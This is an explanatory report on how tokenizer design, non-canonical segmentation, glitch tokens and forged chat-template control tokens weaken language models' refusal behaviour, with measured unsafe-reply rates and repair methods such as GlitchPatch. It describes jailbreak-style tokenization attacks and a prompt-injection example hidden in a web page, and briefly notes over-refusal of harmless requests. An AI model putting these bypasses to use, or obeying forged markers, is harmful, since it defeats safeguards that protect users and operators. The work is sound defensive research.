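# How tokenization and word segmentation weaken the safety behaviour of language models

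## How text becomes tokens and where safety can fail

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of numbers and predicts which number should come next. A second, much simpler program, the tokenizer, converts the user's text into these numbers. It cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single letters or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with an identifier, its fixed number in the model's vocabulary. The model receives only these identifiers, not the letters.

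Companies that offer chat models train them to decline harmful requests, and that training also uses token identifiers. Users cannot see the sequence of identifiers that their request becomes, and a different sequence for the same request sometimes gets a different answer. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) argues that tokenizer design creates security holes that developers tend to overlook, and that adversarial testing should cover tokenizer design. It is a position paper without experiments of its own, so it gives a reason to test but does not measure the danger.

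Models also misjudge plain sentences made of ordinary tokens, and a better tokenizer would not fix those failures. Anyone diagnosing and repairing a failure needs to know whether the tokenizer caused it, which takes some knowledge of how text is split into tokens.

### Why models use pieces of words

Using words as tokens, the obvious choice, requires a separate vocabulary entry for every form of a word (love, loving, lovingly), according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library. The vocabulary grows large, and any word outside it becomes the same "unknown" token. Using single characters avoids these problems but produces very long sequences in which each token carries little meaning.

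Subwords, or pieces of words, are the compromise. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) dealt with translation systems that had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled other words poorly. Of 100 rare words from the German training text, 56 were compounds, 21 were names, and a few were loanwords or words with regular endings. A competent translator could work out most of these from their parts, so the system should keep common words whole and split rare ones.

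Developers can choose a tokenizer's pieces with an adapted form of byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Hugging Face's toy example has five words with their frequencies: hug (10), pug (5), pun (12), bun (4) and hugs (5). The most frequent pair is u and g, which occurs 20 times, so the first merge is "ug". The next is "un", which occurs 16 times, and then "hug", which joins h and "ug" and occurs 15 times. The procedure stops when the vocabulary reaches a size chosen beforehand. Many current tokenizers start from the 256 possible byte values instead of letters, so they can represent any text. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 entries, made up of 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and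 one token for the end of a text.

Once learning is over, the counts no longer matter. The tokenizer keeps the ordered list of merges and applies it to whatever text arrives. Here is an invented list of five merges at work on the word "garden":

| Order | Merge | State of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | g / a / r / d / e / n |
| 1 | e + n → en | g / a / r / d / en |
| 2 | a + r → ar | g / ar / d / en |
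| 3 | d + en → den | g / ar / den |
| 4 | g + ar → gar | gar / den |
| 5 | gar + d → gard | gar / den (nothing to merge) |

The last merge would be useful for a word like "regard", but it can't apply to "garden" because an earlier merge has already made the d part of another token. The result is gar/den, two tokens unrelated to what a garden is. The split depends on the order of the merges, which is based on frequencies in the text the developers happened to use, not on meaning.

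Two other methods can take the same vocabulary and split the word differently. WordPiece, which Google developed for its BERT model, keeps the finished vocabulary but not the merges. As *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020) defines it, the tokenizer takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then does the same to the remainder. For "garden" that yields gard/en. In a similar example from Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, one small vocabulary splits "hugs" into hug/s by longest match and hu/gs by merges. Unigram, which Kudo (2018) proposed in *Subword Regularization*, gives every token a probability and picks the split whose token probabilities have the highest product. Suppose gar has probability 0.001, den 0.004, gard 0.0005 and en 0.02. Then gar/den scores 0.000004 and gard/en 0.00001, so Unigram picks gard/en, provided that the splits into smaller pieces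 score lower. A standard method, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the best split without listing them all. *What Language is This?* (2026) notes that it takes time proportional to the length of the text multiplied by the length of the longest token.

The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use BPE, and researchers have run most of the relevant safety experiments on them. T5, XLNet and several other models use Unigram, according to Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization*.

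### One text, many token sequences

A tokenizer of this kind always gives the same output for the same text. That output is the canonical tokenization. The vocabulary usually allows others. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write the full set for a text x as

T(x) = { t ∈ V* : decode(t) = x },

where V* stands for all sequences of vocabulary tokens and "decode" means joining the tokens back into text. The canonical tokenization is one member of this set, and every other member is a non-canonical tokenization. All of them spell x exactly, down to the last space.

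A string of n characters can be split into tokens in 2^(n−1) ways if every substring is in the vocabulary, because each of the n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters either is a token boundary or is not. *Computational Complexity of Segmentation* (2022) derives this count by matching each split to a string of n − 1 binary digits. The word "lamp" has three gaps and so eight splits: lamp, l/amp, la/mp, lam/p, l/a/mp, l/am/p, la/m/p and l/a/m/p.

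Real vocabularies lack many substrings, which reduces the number of possible splits. "Garden" could have 32 splits in principle, but the six letters and five merges in the table above allow only 11: nine with a boundary between "r" and "d", and two that use "gard". The total still grows quickly with length. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. (Six letters would allow at most 32, so the count presumably includes the space mark that the tokenizer puts in front of a word.) The abstract of their paper has more than 10^267 tokenizations.

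A word can be split differently without producing more tokens. For example, gard/en has two tokens, as does the canonical gar/den. Fragmentation means splitting a word into more or smaller tokens than usual, as in g/ar/d/en. Both kinds of split change the numbers that enter the model. In Kudo's example, "Hello World" becomes 13586, 137, 255 when the first cut falls after "Hell", and 320, 7363, 255 when it falls after "H". Only 255, the number for "World", stays the same.

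A token sequence is canonical if joining its tokens into text and running the tokenizer on that text gives the same sequence, which is easy to check. For BPE, the comparison can also show which tokens are at fault, because *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proves that a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical, so one non-canonical pair is enough to make a long prompt non-canonical.

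A model can assign a higher probability to a non-canonical split of a word than to the canonical one. Geh and colleagues found that Google's Gemma model gave the split tongue/less a probability of 0.518, against 0.474 for the canonical split of "tongueless", which breaks the word at less natural places. The canonical form matters because it is almost the only form used in training. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) observed that models still handle other splits surprisingly well, roughly as if the text had spelling mistakes in it. If a model could not interpret an unfamiliar split, a harmful request in that form would get no useful answer. If it can interpret the request, safety depends on whether its tendency to refuse carries over as well.

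### Refusal, guard models and control tokens

A model fresh from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to continue text, has no particular tendency to decline anything. Refusal comes from safety training afterwards. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect harmful prompts, pair each with a polite refusal, mix the pairs into ordinary instruction data and train the model to imitate the replies. For a prompt x and a target reply of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the quantity

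−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the reply. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites an earlier finding that refusals need make up only about 5 per cent of such data for the model to respond safely to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts. That is cheap. It also means that a fairly small set of examples has to stand for every way of making a harmful request, and x in the formula is a token sequence, normally the canonical one. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, suggest that safety training therefore moves probability away from harmful answers mainly around the canonical tokenization and leaves the rest less protected.

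Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and receives a score for each. Earlier versions based the score on whether the model had correctly refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a later OpenAI method that penalises unsafe replies according to their severity and otherwise rewards helpfulness, so the model may answer the harmless part of a doubtful request.

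Strange tokens complicate the measurement of safety failures. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers rather than refuses. Some researchers detect refusals by their opening words. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), for instance, looks for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" at the start of a reply. If a tester counts every other reply as a successful attack, the successes will include careful partial answers as well as the gibberish that strange tokens are likely to produce.

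Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse using three different methods and found that the training method, as well as the data, affected how the models computed a refusal. No method kept refusal from being concentrated in a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and allowing small corrections afterwards. A weakness found in one model is therefore a reason to test other models for it, but poor evidence of whether they share it.

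Many systems pair the chat model with a guard model, a separate classifier that labels a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe so that the system can block anything unsafe. The guard model has its own training and often its own tokenizer, so it can miss a request that the chat model would have refused, or flag one that the chat model would have answered.

Control tokens also mark who is speaking. The model receives a chat as one continuous token sequence, not as the separate messages shown on screen. A chat template, a small script that ships with the model, joins the messages and inserts reserved tokens that open the user's turn, close it, and open the assistant's reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use quite different markers despite sharing an ancestor, and warns that using the wrong ones would make performance drastically worse. If the marker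 that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue writing the user's message. Newer templates mark more than turns. The Qwen3 template, examined in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, also has markers around the model's reasoning, and others mark the results of tools such as a web search.

These markers affect how much authority the model gives to a piece of text. A chat model learns to treat the system message, which contains the service operator's instructions, differently from a document that a user has pasted in. The reserved identifiers show where one stops and the other starts in the token sequence.

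### Five cases to test

Some vocabulary entries, called glitch tokens, appear so rarely in training that the model hardly learns what to do with them. When researchers asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, what it knew about "TheNitrome", it began to talk about curry. With a space after "The", it correctly described a game developer. BPE can create such entries on its own. Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", an intermediate step in building "safeguard". A later merge absorbed every occurrence of "safeguar" in their training text, so the entry stays in the vocabulary but the network never learns how to use it.

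Splitting the same text into different tokens isolates the tokenizer's effect more cleanly than any other case. For example, a model might receive "How often should I water a garden?" with "garden" split as gard/en instead of gar/den. Both versions decode to the same question, so if the answer changes, the segmentation must be the cause, provided that the tester has ruled out random variation between runs.

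If someone respells "garden" as "gadren", a reader can still read it easily, but the merge table above now produces g/a/d/r/en, five tokens instead of two. Respelling changes the characters as well as the tokens, so a safety failure has two possible explanations. The model may have failed to recognise the word because of how it was split, or it may have recognised the word and treated the odd spelling as a sign of a different kind of conversation.

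An attacker can forge a control token by typing its characters into ordinary text. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) points out that tokenizers commonly turn those characters into the same reserved identifier that the chat template uses. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page about tulips that contains the characters for a system message marker, followed by an instruction to end every summary with the word "tulip". If the tokenizer turns those characters into the reserved identifier, the model cannot tell from the marker itself that the instruction came from the web page.

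**Ordinary text with a misjudged meaning.** A programmer asks, "How do I kill a Python process?" and the model refuses. Each word is common, the spelling is correct and the tokenization is canonical. The model failed at composition, which is building a sentence's meaning from its parts and their arrangement, because it gave "kill" more weight than "process". Refusing safe requests is a known side effect of safety training, and *Every Sample Counts* adds an explicit training constraint to limit it. A model can also make the opposite mistake and answer a harmful request because it contains no alarming word.

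An outsider can bring about most of these by typing. The exception is the second.

| Case | Characters | Token sequence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly learned token | Unusual string | Canonical | Text box, if typing the string produces the token |
| Same text, cut differently | Unchanged | Non-canonical | Token identifiers |
| Respelled word | Changed | Canonical for the new spelling | Text box |
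| Forged control token | Include a marker's own characters | Contains reserved identifiers | Text box, or any document that the model reads |
| Misjudged meaning | Ordinary | Canonical | Text box |

When a system accepts only text, its tokenizer splits the same text the same way every time. A user can move the boundaries by adding a space or dropping a letter, but that changes the text and is therefore a respelling. Forcing the split gard/en on an unaltered "garden" requires giving the model token identifiers directly. Anyone running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, can do this, and some servers also allow it remotely. Mintlify's page on the completions endpoint of vLLM, a program for serving language models, lists arrays of token identifiers among the accepted prompts, whereas OpenVINO's *OpenAI API completions endpoint* describes a server that follows the same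 general format but accepts only a single string. Testers can check which inputs a system accepts to avoid testing segmentation attacks that its customers couldn't carry out. Access to token identifiers also matters for forged control tokens, because a caller who supplies identifiers can include a reserved one directly. Yang and colleagues say that no defence inside the tokenizer can stop such a caller.

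Non-canonical sequences also occur without an attacker. Ghosh and Jyothi point to developers who prune or replace a tokenizer after pretraining, which splits familiar text into unfamiliar pieces. Models also generate non-canonical sequences themselves. Geh, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of canonical output fell as the generated text grew longer, mostly in code and in languages other than English. A server that keeps the generated token IDs as the conversation history, instead of decoding and re-encoding the text, will feed these sequences back to the model on the next turn.

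## Finding and repairing tokens the model never learned properly

A glitch token can make a model malfunction even in a canonical sequence, because the model has learned almost nothing about what the token means. When a model receives a token's identifier, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that represents the token in every later calculation. Embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them as their tokens appear in text. After enough examples, an embedding carries information about what its token means and how people use it. If a token never appears in the training text, its embedding never acquires that information.

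### How a token misses its training

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, and from a smaller body of text. A string can therefore appear often enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own vocabulary entry, but rarely or never in the model's training text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched 24 models for such tokens and concluded that, apart from vocabulary size, the mismatch between the two bodies of text had the most effect on how many a model contained.

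The best evidence that mismatched training data leaves tokens badly trained comes from models that share a tokenizer. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B trained the tokenizer and model on the same dataset, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 badly trained tokens in it. OLMo v1.7, which uses nearly the same tokenizer but different training data, has 178. GPT-2 Medium has 49, while GPT-J, an independent model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, has 200. Data can't be the whole explanation, because two of Google's Gemma models share a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet the smaller one has 3,161 confirmed cases and the larger one has 800.

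A single file can be enough to create a token. The StarCoder2 project published the text used to train its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace several long, useless tokens to one document that demonstrates how long a variable name can be in Java. Others came from one file of answers to a word game, sorted by Swiss German dialect. BPE's leftover intermediate pieces, like "safeguar", are another source of poorly learned tokens.

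### From SolidGoldMagikarp to GPT-6

Glitch tokens became widely known in 2023, when Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found a group of strings that GPT-2 and GPT-3 models could not handle. The most famous was the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front. Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 had similar trouble with another username, which it read as "jndl" or "JDL" when asked to repeat it. The name probably belonged to a user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting, which would explain why it has its own token. Land and Bartolo did not confirm SolidGoldMagikarp as badly trained in GPT-2, where the token originated, but they did in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on other text.

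Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) say in *GlitchPatch* that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one report for each model. Only the GPT-5 report, Finke's *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), clearly describes a glitch token. Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and got a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The model seems to have learned some of the token's meaning but not its spelling. Finke found candidate tokens by studying gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes its tokenizer as an extension of the one used for GPT-4o, and Finke reports that GPT-5 uses that tokenizer too. Researchers can therefore use an open model to find possible glitch tokens in a closed model with a related tokenizer.

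The Claude report describes a different fault. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, sent a short message that referred to text "below" and ended in a dash, with nothing below it. Claude wrote the sort of text a user might have pasted there instead of asking what was missing. The blog Austin's Nerdy Things, in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"*, followed up with 649 calls through Amazon's service and 720 to Anthropic's own. A message of three dashes, which draws a horizontal line in Markdown, often produced an entire document. Two dashes did not, nor did the HTML code for the same line. When the message broke off after "post" in a file header, some replies continued from that word, as in "post_id".

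Three dashes are common in code and web text, so an untrained embedding is a poor explanation. The model seems to misjudge whether the user has finished. Without a system message saying that it was chatting with a user, the model wrote documents in 7 to 10 out of 12 trials. Adding that one-line message stopped the behaviour in all 24 trials.

For GPT-6, the GlitchPatch paper cites a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an endless loop of repeated tokens. Badly trained tokens can cause loops, and Land and Bartolo saw OpenAI models older than GPT-4o degrade into repetition when given them. But in one of the Opus 5 runs, the model treated the user's message as empty, drafted a sensible reply, and then wrote "Done." on 27 separate lines before sending it. A tester who sees a loop should look for a token that triggers it before blaming the tokenizer. The paper's own tests on recent open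 models, described below, are better evidence than these reports that the problem persists.

### Picking out suspects from the embeddings

Vocabularies can now have more than 250,000 entries. Testing each one with several prompts is possible but slow, so Land and Bartolo use measurements that need little compute to find tokens the model may not have learned properly, then prompt the model only about those.

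Land and Bartolo first decode and re-encode each token on its own. If the same identifier doesn't come back, no ordinary text produces that token, and they call it unreachable. Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens. Testers can reasonably skip unreachable tokens when a system accepts only text, but a caller who can send identifiers can still use them. Control tokens and tokens that hold only part of a character also need separate treatment, because a tester can't simply place them in a prompt as ordinary words.

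The next measurement is the length, or norm, of each input embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. An input embedding changes when its token appears in the training text. Otherwise, only weight decay changes it, by shrinking the model's weights slightly at every step. An unseen token's embedding therefore shrinks towards zero or, if the developers left embeddings out of weight decay, stays at its starting value, which is usually small. A very short embedding is a sign that the model may not have learned its token properly.

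Some models use one table of embeddings both for reading tokens and for predicting them. Every training step then changes every row, because the model must learn to give low scores to all the tokens that are not the right prediction. Tokens that are never right get pushed in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo take a set R of tokens that are certainly untrained, such as placeholders that the developers reserved and never used, and average their embeddings:

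u = (1/|R|) Σ Eᵢ, for all i in R.

They then measure how far the direction of every other token's embedding differs from that average:

d(i) = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖).

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and u is (−3, −4). A token at (−6, −8) points the same way as u, so its distance is 0, which strongly suggests the model never learned it properly. A token at (4, −3) is at right angles to u, so its distance is 1.

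Land and Bartolo checked these measurements on OLMo because its training data is public. The measurements correlated with how often each token occurred in training, across ten orders of magnitude.

Embedding length is a less reliable sign of poorly learned tokens in some other models. In gpt-oss, Finke found about 936 tokens with very short embeddings, but nearly all were reserved tokens or bytes that normal text never contains. The real junk tokens, including phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, had unusually long embeddings, so a tester who looked only for short ones would have missed them. A commenter on Finke's post objected that embedding length reflects many influences and that the argument from weight decay depends on training details that OpenAI may not have disclosed. Embeddings are useful for deciding which tokens to test first, but they are weak evidence that a token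 was learned properly.

### Confirming the suspects by prompting

Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2 per cent of the vocabulary with repetitive prompts that make a normal token almost certain to come next. They confirm a token as poorly learned if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1 per cent. On OLMo they also tested the entire vocabulary of 49,575 tokens and confirmed 191, of which 175 were among the 993 tokens in the most suspicious 2 per cent.

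The test produces both false positives and false negatives. A model may fail on a token it has learned well because it drops the word's leading space or translates a foreign word into English. Other tokens pass the strict threshold but still cause errors in ordinary use.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) later noticed, in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, that glitch tokens cluster together in the embedding space. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links neighbouring embeddings into a graph and repeatedly narrows it down to likely clusters. It needed 73.40 per cent fewer queries than an exhaustive search. Its precision reached 99.44 per cent, so hardly any of the tokens it flagged were false alarms, but its average recall was 63.20 per cent, so on average it missed more than a third of the glitch tokens.

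In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) label a small sample of tokens by hand, record the activations (the intermediate values that the model computes) for each, and train a classifier to recognise the abnormal pattern that glitch tokens produce. According to *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026), GlitchMiner relies on the finding that glitch tokens make a model less certain of its next prediction, and uses gradients to search for tokens that have this effect.

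GlitchHunter's developers also widened the definition of a glitch token, so that a token counts as one unless the model can repeat it, spell it out and count its characters. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, which tests the same skills with more varied prompts. The GlitchPatch team used it to test every entry in ten vocabularies. To pass, a model had to repeat the string byte for byte, give its letters in the right order and count its characters exactly.

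All the embedding methods need the model's weights. For a closed model, a tester can take a list of candidate tokens from an open model with the same tokenizer and ask the closed model to repeat them. Land and Bartolo did this with OpenAI's models. When they had only a tokenizer, as with Claude 2, they looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, and some of these caused problems in Claude 2.1. None had any effect on the Claude 3 family, which apparently uses a different tokenizer. The open-source scanner garak includes a glitch-token test, with a subset of 100 tokens for faster runs. Passing this test means little unless the tested model uses the same tokenizer as the models the list came from.

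### Why the counts differ so much

Published estimates of the share of glitch tokens in a vocabulary range from well under 1 per cent to nearly 20 per cent, mostly because studies define glitch tokens differently.

| What counts as a failure | Llama, 8B | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under 1% in every repetition prompt; top 2% of suspects only (Land and Bartolo) | 556 (0.43%) | 2,450 (1.62%) |
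| Fails to repeat the token (GlitchPatch paper) | 11,733 (9.15%) | 16,884 (6.80%) |
| Fails to repeat or spell it | 16,579 (12.93%) | 23,706 (9.55%) |
| Fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |

The top row covers two older models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 32B, and the other rows cover Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. The Llama comparison is reasonably fair because the two models have vocabularies of the same size, but the two Qwen vocabularies differ a good deal.

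The counts differ even more for Llama 2. Fan and colleagues used one repetition prompt on the chat version of the 7B model and classed 4,743 of 31,771 tokens as glitches. Land and Bartolo tested only 639 tokens in Llama 2 7B and confirmed 20. Testing so few limited how many they could find, but most of the 639 still passed. They were looking for tokens that the model can hardly produce, whereas Fan and colleagues counted any token for which the model didn't give the expected answer.

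The wide definition also measures the model's general skill. Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B model but 15,878 failures instead of 22,026. In the 8B model, about a quarter of the glitch tokens fail only the counting task. The GlitchPatch paper defends that task by noting that at least 80 per cent of every vocabulary passes it, which shows that the models can count characters. But a model that counts the letters of a short, common word correctly can still miscount those of a long, rare one with a usable embedding. A security audit should start with the strict list. The wide list is more useful for a service that has to copy names and codes exactly.

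### Tokens that hold part of a character

UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, stores each character as one to four bytes. The euro sign takes three: E2, 82 and AC. A tokenizer that merges bytes without regard to character boundaries can create a token for only the first two, E2 82. No one can type that token alone. It appears only when the next token supplies the missing byte.

These incomplete tokens easily escape testing. Land and Bartolo leave them out of their prompts because they can't be displayed as text, although the embedding measurements still show which ones were rare in training. GlitchQuiz, as the GlitchPatch team applied it, uses whatever part of the token is readable, or questions about its individual bytes. The 11 byte values from F5 to FF never occur in valid UTF-8, so their tokens are almost certainly untrained and make useful reference points for the set R above. Among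 the shortest embeddings in gpt-oss, Finke also found a five-byte token that may be a Chinese compound from a corrupted web page, with its first character in an older encoding and its second in UTF-8.

Incomplete tokens can also fail in pairs. One token may end with the first bytes of a character and another may begin with the last. The model may have learned each token alongside its usual neighbours, but together the two may form a valid character that was almost never split that way in the training data. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) call such pairs improbable bigrams and used them to expose weaknesses in byte-level tokenizers. An attacker only needs to type the text, and a tester who checks the vocabulary one token at a time won't find these pairs.

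### Nonsense, ignored instructions and unsafe replies

Glitch tokens clearly produce wrong answers. In an example from the GlitchPatch paper, a model asked about "fort awesome" describes a library of icons, but when asked about "fortawesome", a single glitch token, it describes a game about building forts. The researchers also tested 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models in more realistic tasks. The models answered questions about a named entity correctly 43.7 per cent of the time, copied a sentence exactly 39.5 per cent of the time and completed code with the right identifier 52.6 per cent of the time. Such mistakes matter in an automated system that passes a file name or a database field to its next step.

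There is less evidence that a glitch token makes a model lose track of everything else in the prompt. The same team wrote sentences around 1,500 glitch tokens and asked three models about the ordinary words nearby. Accuracy was 89.4 per cent before the repair and 89.3 per cent after it. If the tokens had been disrupting the rest of the sentence, repairing them should have raised accuracy. Glitch tokens by the wide definition also do little damage in everyday text. They appeared in 1.9 per cent of the questions in four standard benchmarks, and the answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 7 of the 489 cases in which the repair changed the input.

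It is less clear whether glitch tokens lead models to answer harmful requests. The GlitchPatch paper cites Land and Bartolo among the works linking these tokens to unsafe output, but Land and Bartolo only raise the possibility, and their experiments test whether models can repeat the tokens. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, however, reports an average unsafe rate of 96.36 per cent across the models before repair. It also reports that simple methods were enough to exploit the tokens.

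Largely the same team repeated the exercise for GlitchPatch and found a rate of 23.4 per cent. They inserted randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and the rates ranged from 17.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B to 30.9 per cent for Mistral-7B. The gap between this result and the earlier 96 per cent probably reflects the choice of models, tokens and prompts. The lower figure is the better estimate for a randomly chosen glitch token, though a determined attacker may achieve a rate closer to the higher one.

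In the GlitchPatch test, the repair changed only the token identifiers and left the text of each request unchanged, and the unsafe rate fell from 23.4 to 6.1 per cent. So the tokens themselves, and not just the odd-looking string, caused many of the unsafe replies. But the researchers did not run the same requests without the glitch strings, so their results don't measure how much more dangerous a glitch string makes a request. They also limited replies to 64 tokens, enough for a model to start complying but often not enough for it to give any real help. The automated judge agreed with human annotators in 93 of 100 sampled cases, which makes small differences between methods unreliable.

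*One Bad Token* claims that the effect carries over to models with other tokenizers. This needs a different explanation, because another tokenizer will normally split the same string into different tokens, which may be well trained. If the string still weakens refusal in those models, the cause may be that the text is unusual, not that an embedding is untrained. Yeung (2026), in *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, a review for the security company HiddenLayer, judges that glitch tokens often have minimal impact on current models.

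A tester can distinguish between these explanations by running each harmful request in four forms: alone, with the glitch token, with the same string split into well-trained tokens, and with an ordinary rare word in place of the glitch token. If only the version with the glitch token gets an unsafe answer, the embedding is probably the cause.

### Why deleting the merge backfires

The obvious repair is to stop the tokenizer from producing the bad token. In BPE, that means deleting the merge that creates it, so that the text stays split into smaller tokens, which are presumably better trained.

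The token "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B. Hardly anyone writes it as a separate word, but the tokenizer uses it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Removing the merge for "rastructure" therefore leaves "Infrastructure" in three pieces, and the model then fails the tests on "Infrastructure" that it had passed before.

The GlitchPatch team deleted the merges for all known glitch tokens in two models. In Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed 36.82 per cent of the 22,026 glitch tokens (about 8,110) but broke 9.73 per cent of the 106,230 normal tokens (about 10,340), so the glitch rate rose from 17.17 to 18.91 per cent. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 11.86 to 12.74 per cent. Deleting further merges to split the glitch tokens into smaller pieces broke more normal tokens each time, without reliably fixing more glitch tokens.

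### Replacing only the bad token

GlitchPatch runs after the tokenizer and leaves its merges unchanged. A small program finds known glitch tokens in the tokenizer's output and replaces each with other tokens that spell the same text. "Infrastructure" stays whole because the program checks only the finished tokens, not the intermediate merges that produced them. The method depends on the model tolerating non-canonical tokenization.

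Most of the work goes into choosing the replacements, which the developers do once, before the system goes into service. For each glitch token, the program finds ways of spelling it with tokens that passed all three tests. It ranks them by how often their parts, and neighbouring pairs of parts, fail a few extra prompts. The best eight go on to full testing. A candidate must pass three basic checks and then receives a score from 12 further prompts:

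U = fixed/12 − 2 × (broken/passed) − 0.02 × (added/8).

Here "fixed" is the number of prompts that failed with the original token but succeed with the replacement, "broken" is the number that succeeded with the original but fail with the replacement, "passed" is the number that succeeded with the original, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the original token passed 4 prompts, and a two-token replacement fixes 6 of the other 8 without breaking any. It scores 6/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 1/8, or 0.4975, which is above the minimum of 0.05. If it also broke one of the 4 passed prompts, the penalty of 0.5 would bring the score just below zero, and the program would reject it. The highest-scoring replacement must also pass four more prompts that were not used in the selection. If it fails any of them, the program keeps the original token.

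This search accounts for much of the gain. Replacing each glitch token with the pieces last merged to form it fixed only 38 to 44 per cent of cases in three models, against 85 to 89 per cent for GlitchPatch. When the researchers ignored neighbouring pairs, the fix rate on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50 to 81.73 per cent, so tokens that work well separately do not always work well side by side.

Other repairs change the model. GlitchProber corrects abnormal activations while the model runs. GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token*, blends a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbours. GlitchCleaner adds a small trained branch to some of the later layers and switches it on only when the input contains a known glitch token. The GlitchPatch paper compares these three methods with its own on ten models, but it measures unsafe replies on only three.

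| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Preparation | Extra response time | Unsafe replies (23.4% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 h | about 9.2% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 h | none | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 h | about 1% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 h | under 0.1% | 6.1% |

GlitchPatch cut the average glitch rate from 14.88 to 2.27 per cent. It broke no normal tokens because it never touches them, but this is a small advantage in practice. Even GlitchCleaner broke only 713 of the almost 1.6 million normal tokens in the ten vocabularies.

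GlitchEdit fixed fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but left far fewer unsafe replies. A repair's success at spelling and repetition is evidently a poor predictor of its effect on safety, so developers have to measure both.

The fix rates also depend on who does the testing. Fan and colleagues reported 86.88 per cent for GlitchCleaner, well above the 70.73 per cent in the table. They trained it on the same prompt they had used to identify glitch tokens, which may explain part of the difference. They give GlitchProber's original result as 50.08 per cent, about twice what the GlitchPatch team found. Similar caution applies to GlitchPatch's results, because the prompts that select its replacements cover the same three skills as the final test, though in different words. On the more realistic tasks with names, sentences and code, GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2 to 67.8 per cent, a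 large improvement that still leaves nearly a third of the answers wrong.

Replacement cannot repair every glitch token. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5 per cent of them have no alternative spelling, mainly because they are single bytes or other very short units. The replacement table also works for only one version of one model, so developers have to rebuild it after any further training. Building the table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 processors for the models in the study. Developers should also repeat the safety tests after each rebuild, since the retrained model may respond differently to the replacement sequences.

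Developers who are still building a model can avoid much of this. Land and Bartolo advise them to train the tokenizer on text representative of the model's training data, to prepare both in exactly the same way, and to search for badly trained tokens after a small trial run, while the vocabulary is still easy to change. They also suggest limiting how much any one document can contribute to a merge, so that tokens aren't created from a single odd file.

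## Testing whether refusal survives a different segmentation of the same text

A glitch token appears in an odd-looking string, so a tester can't be sure whether the model reacted to the token or to the text. Changing only the segmentation avoids this problem because the characters stay the same.

A model that stops refusing may no longer understand the request, so a fair test has to measure comprehension as well as refusal.

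### Counting how far a segmentation has moved

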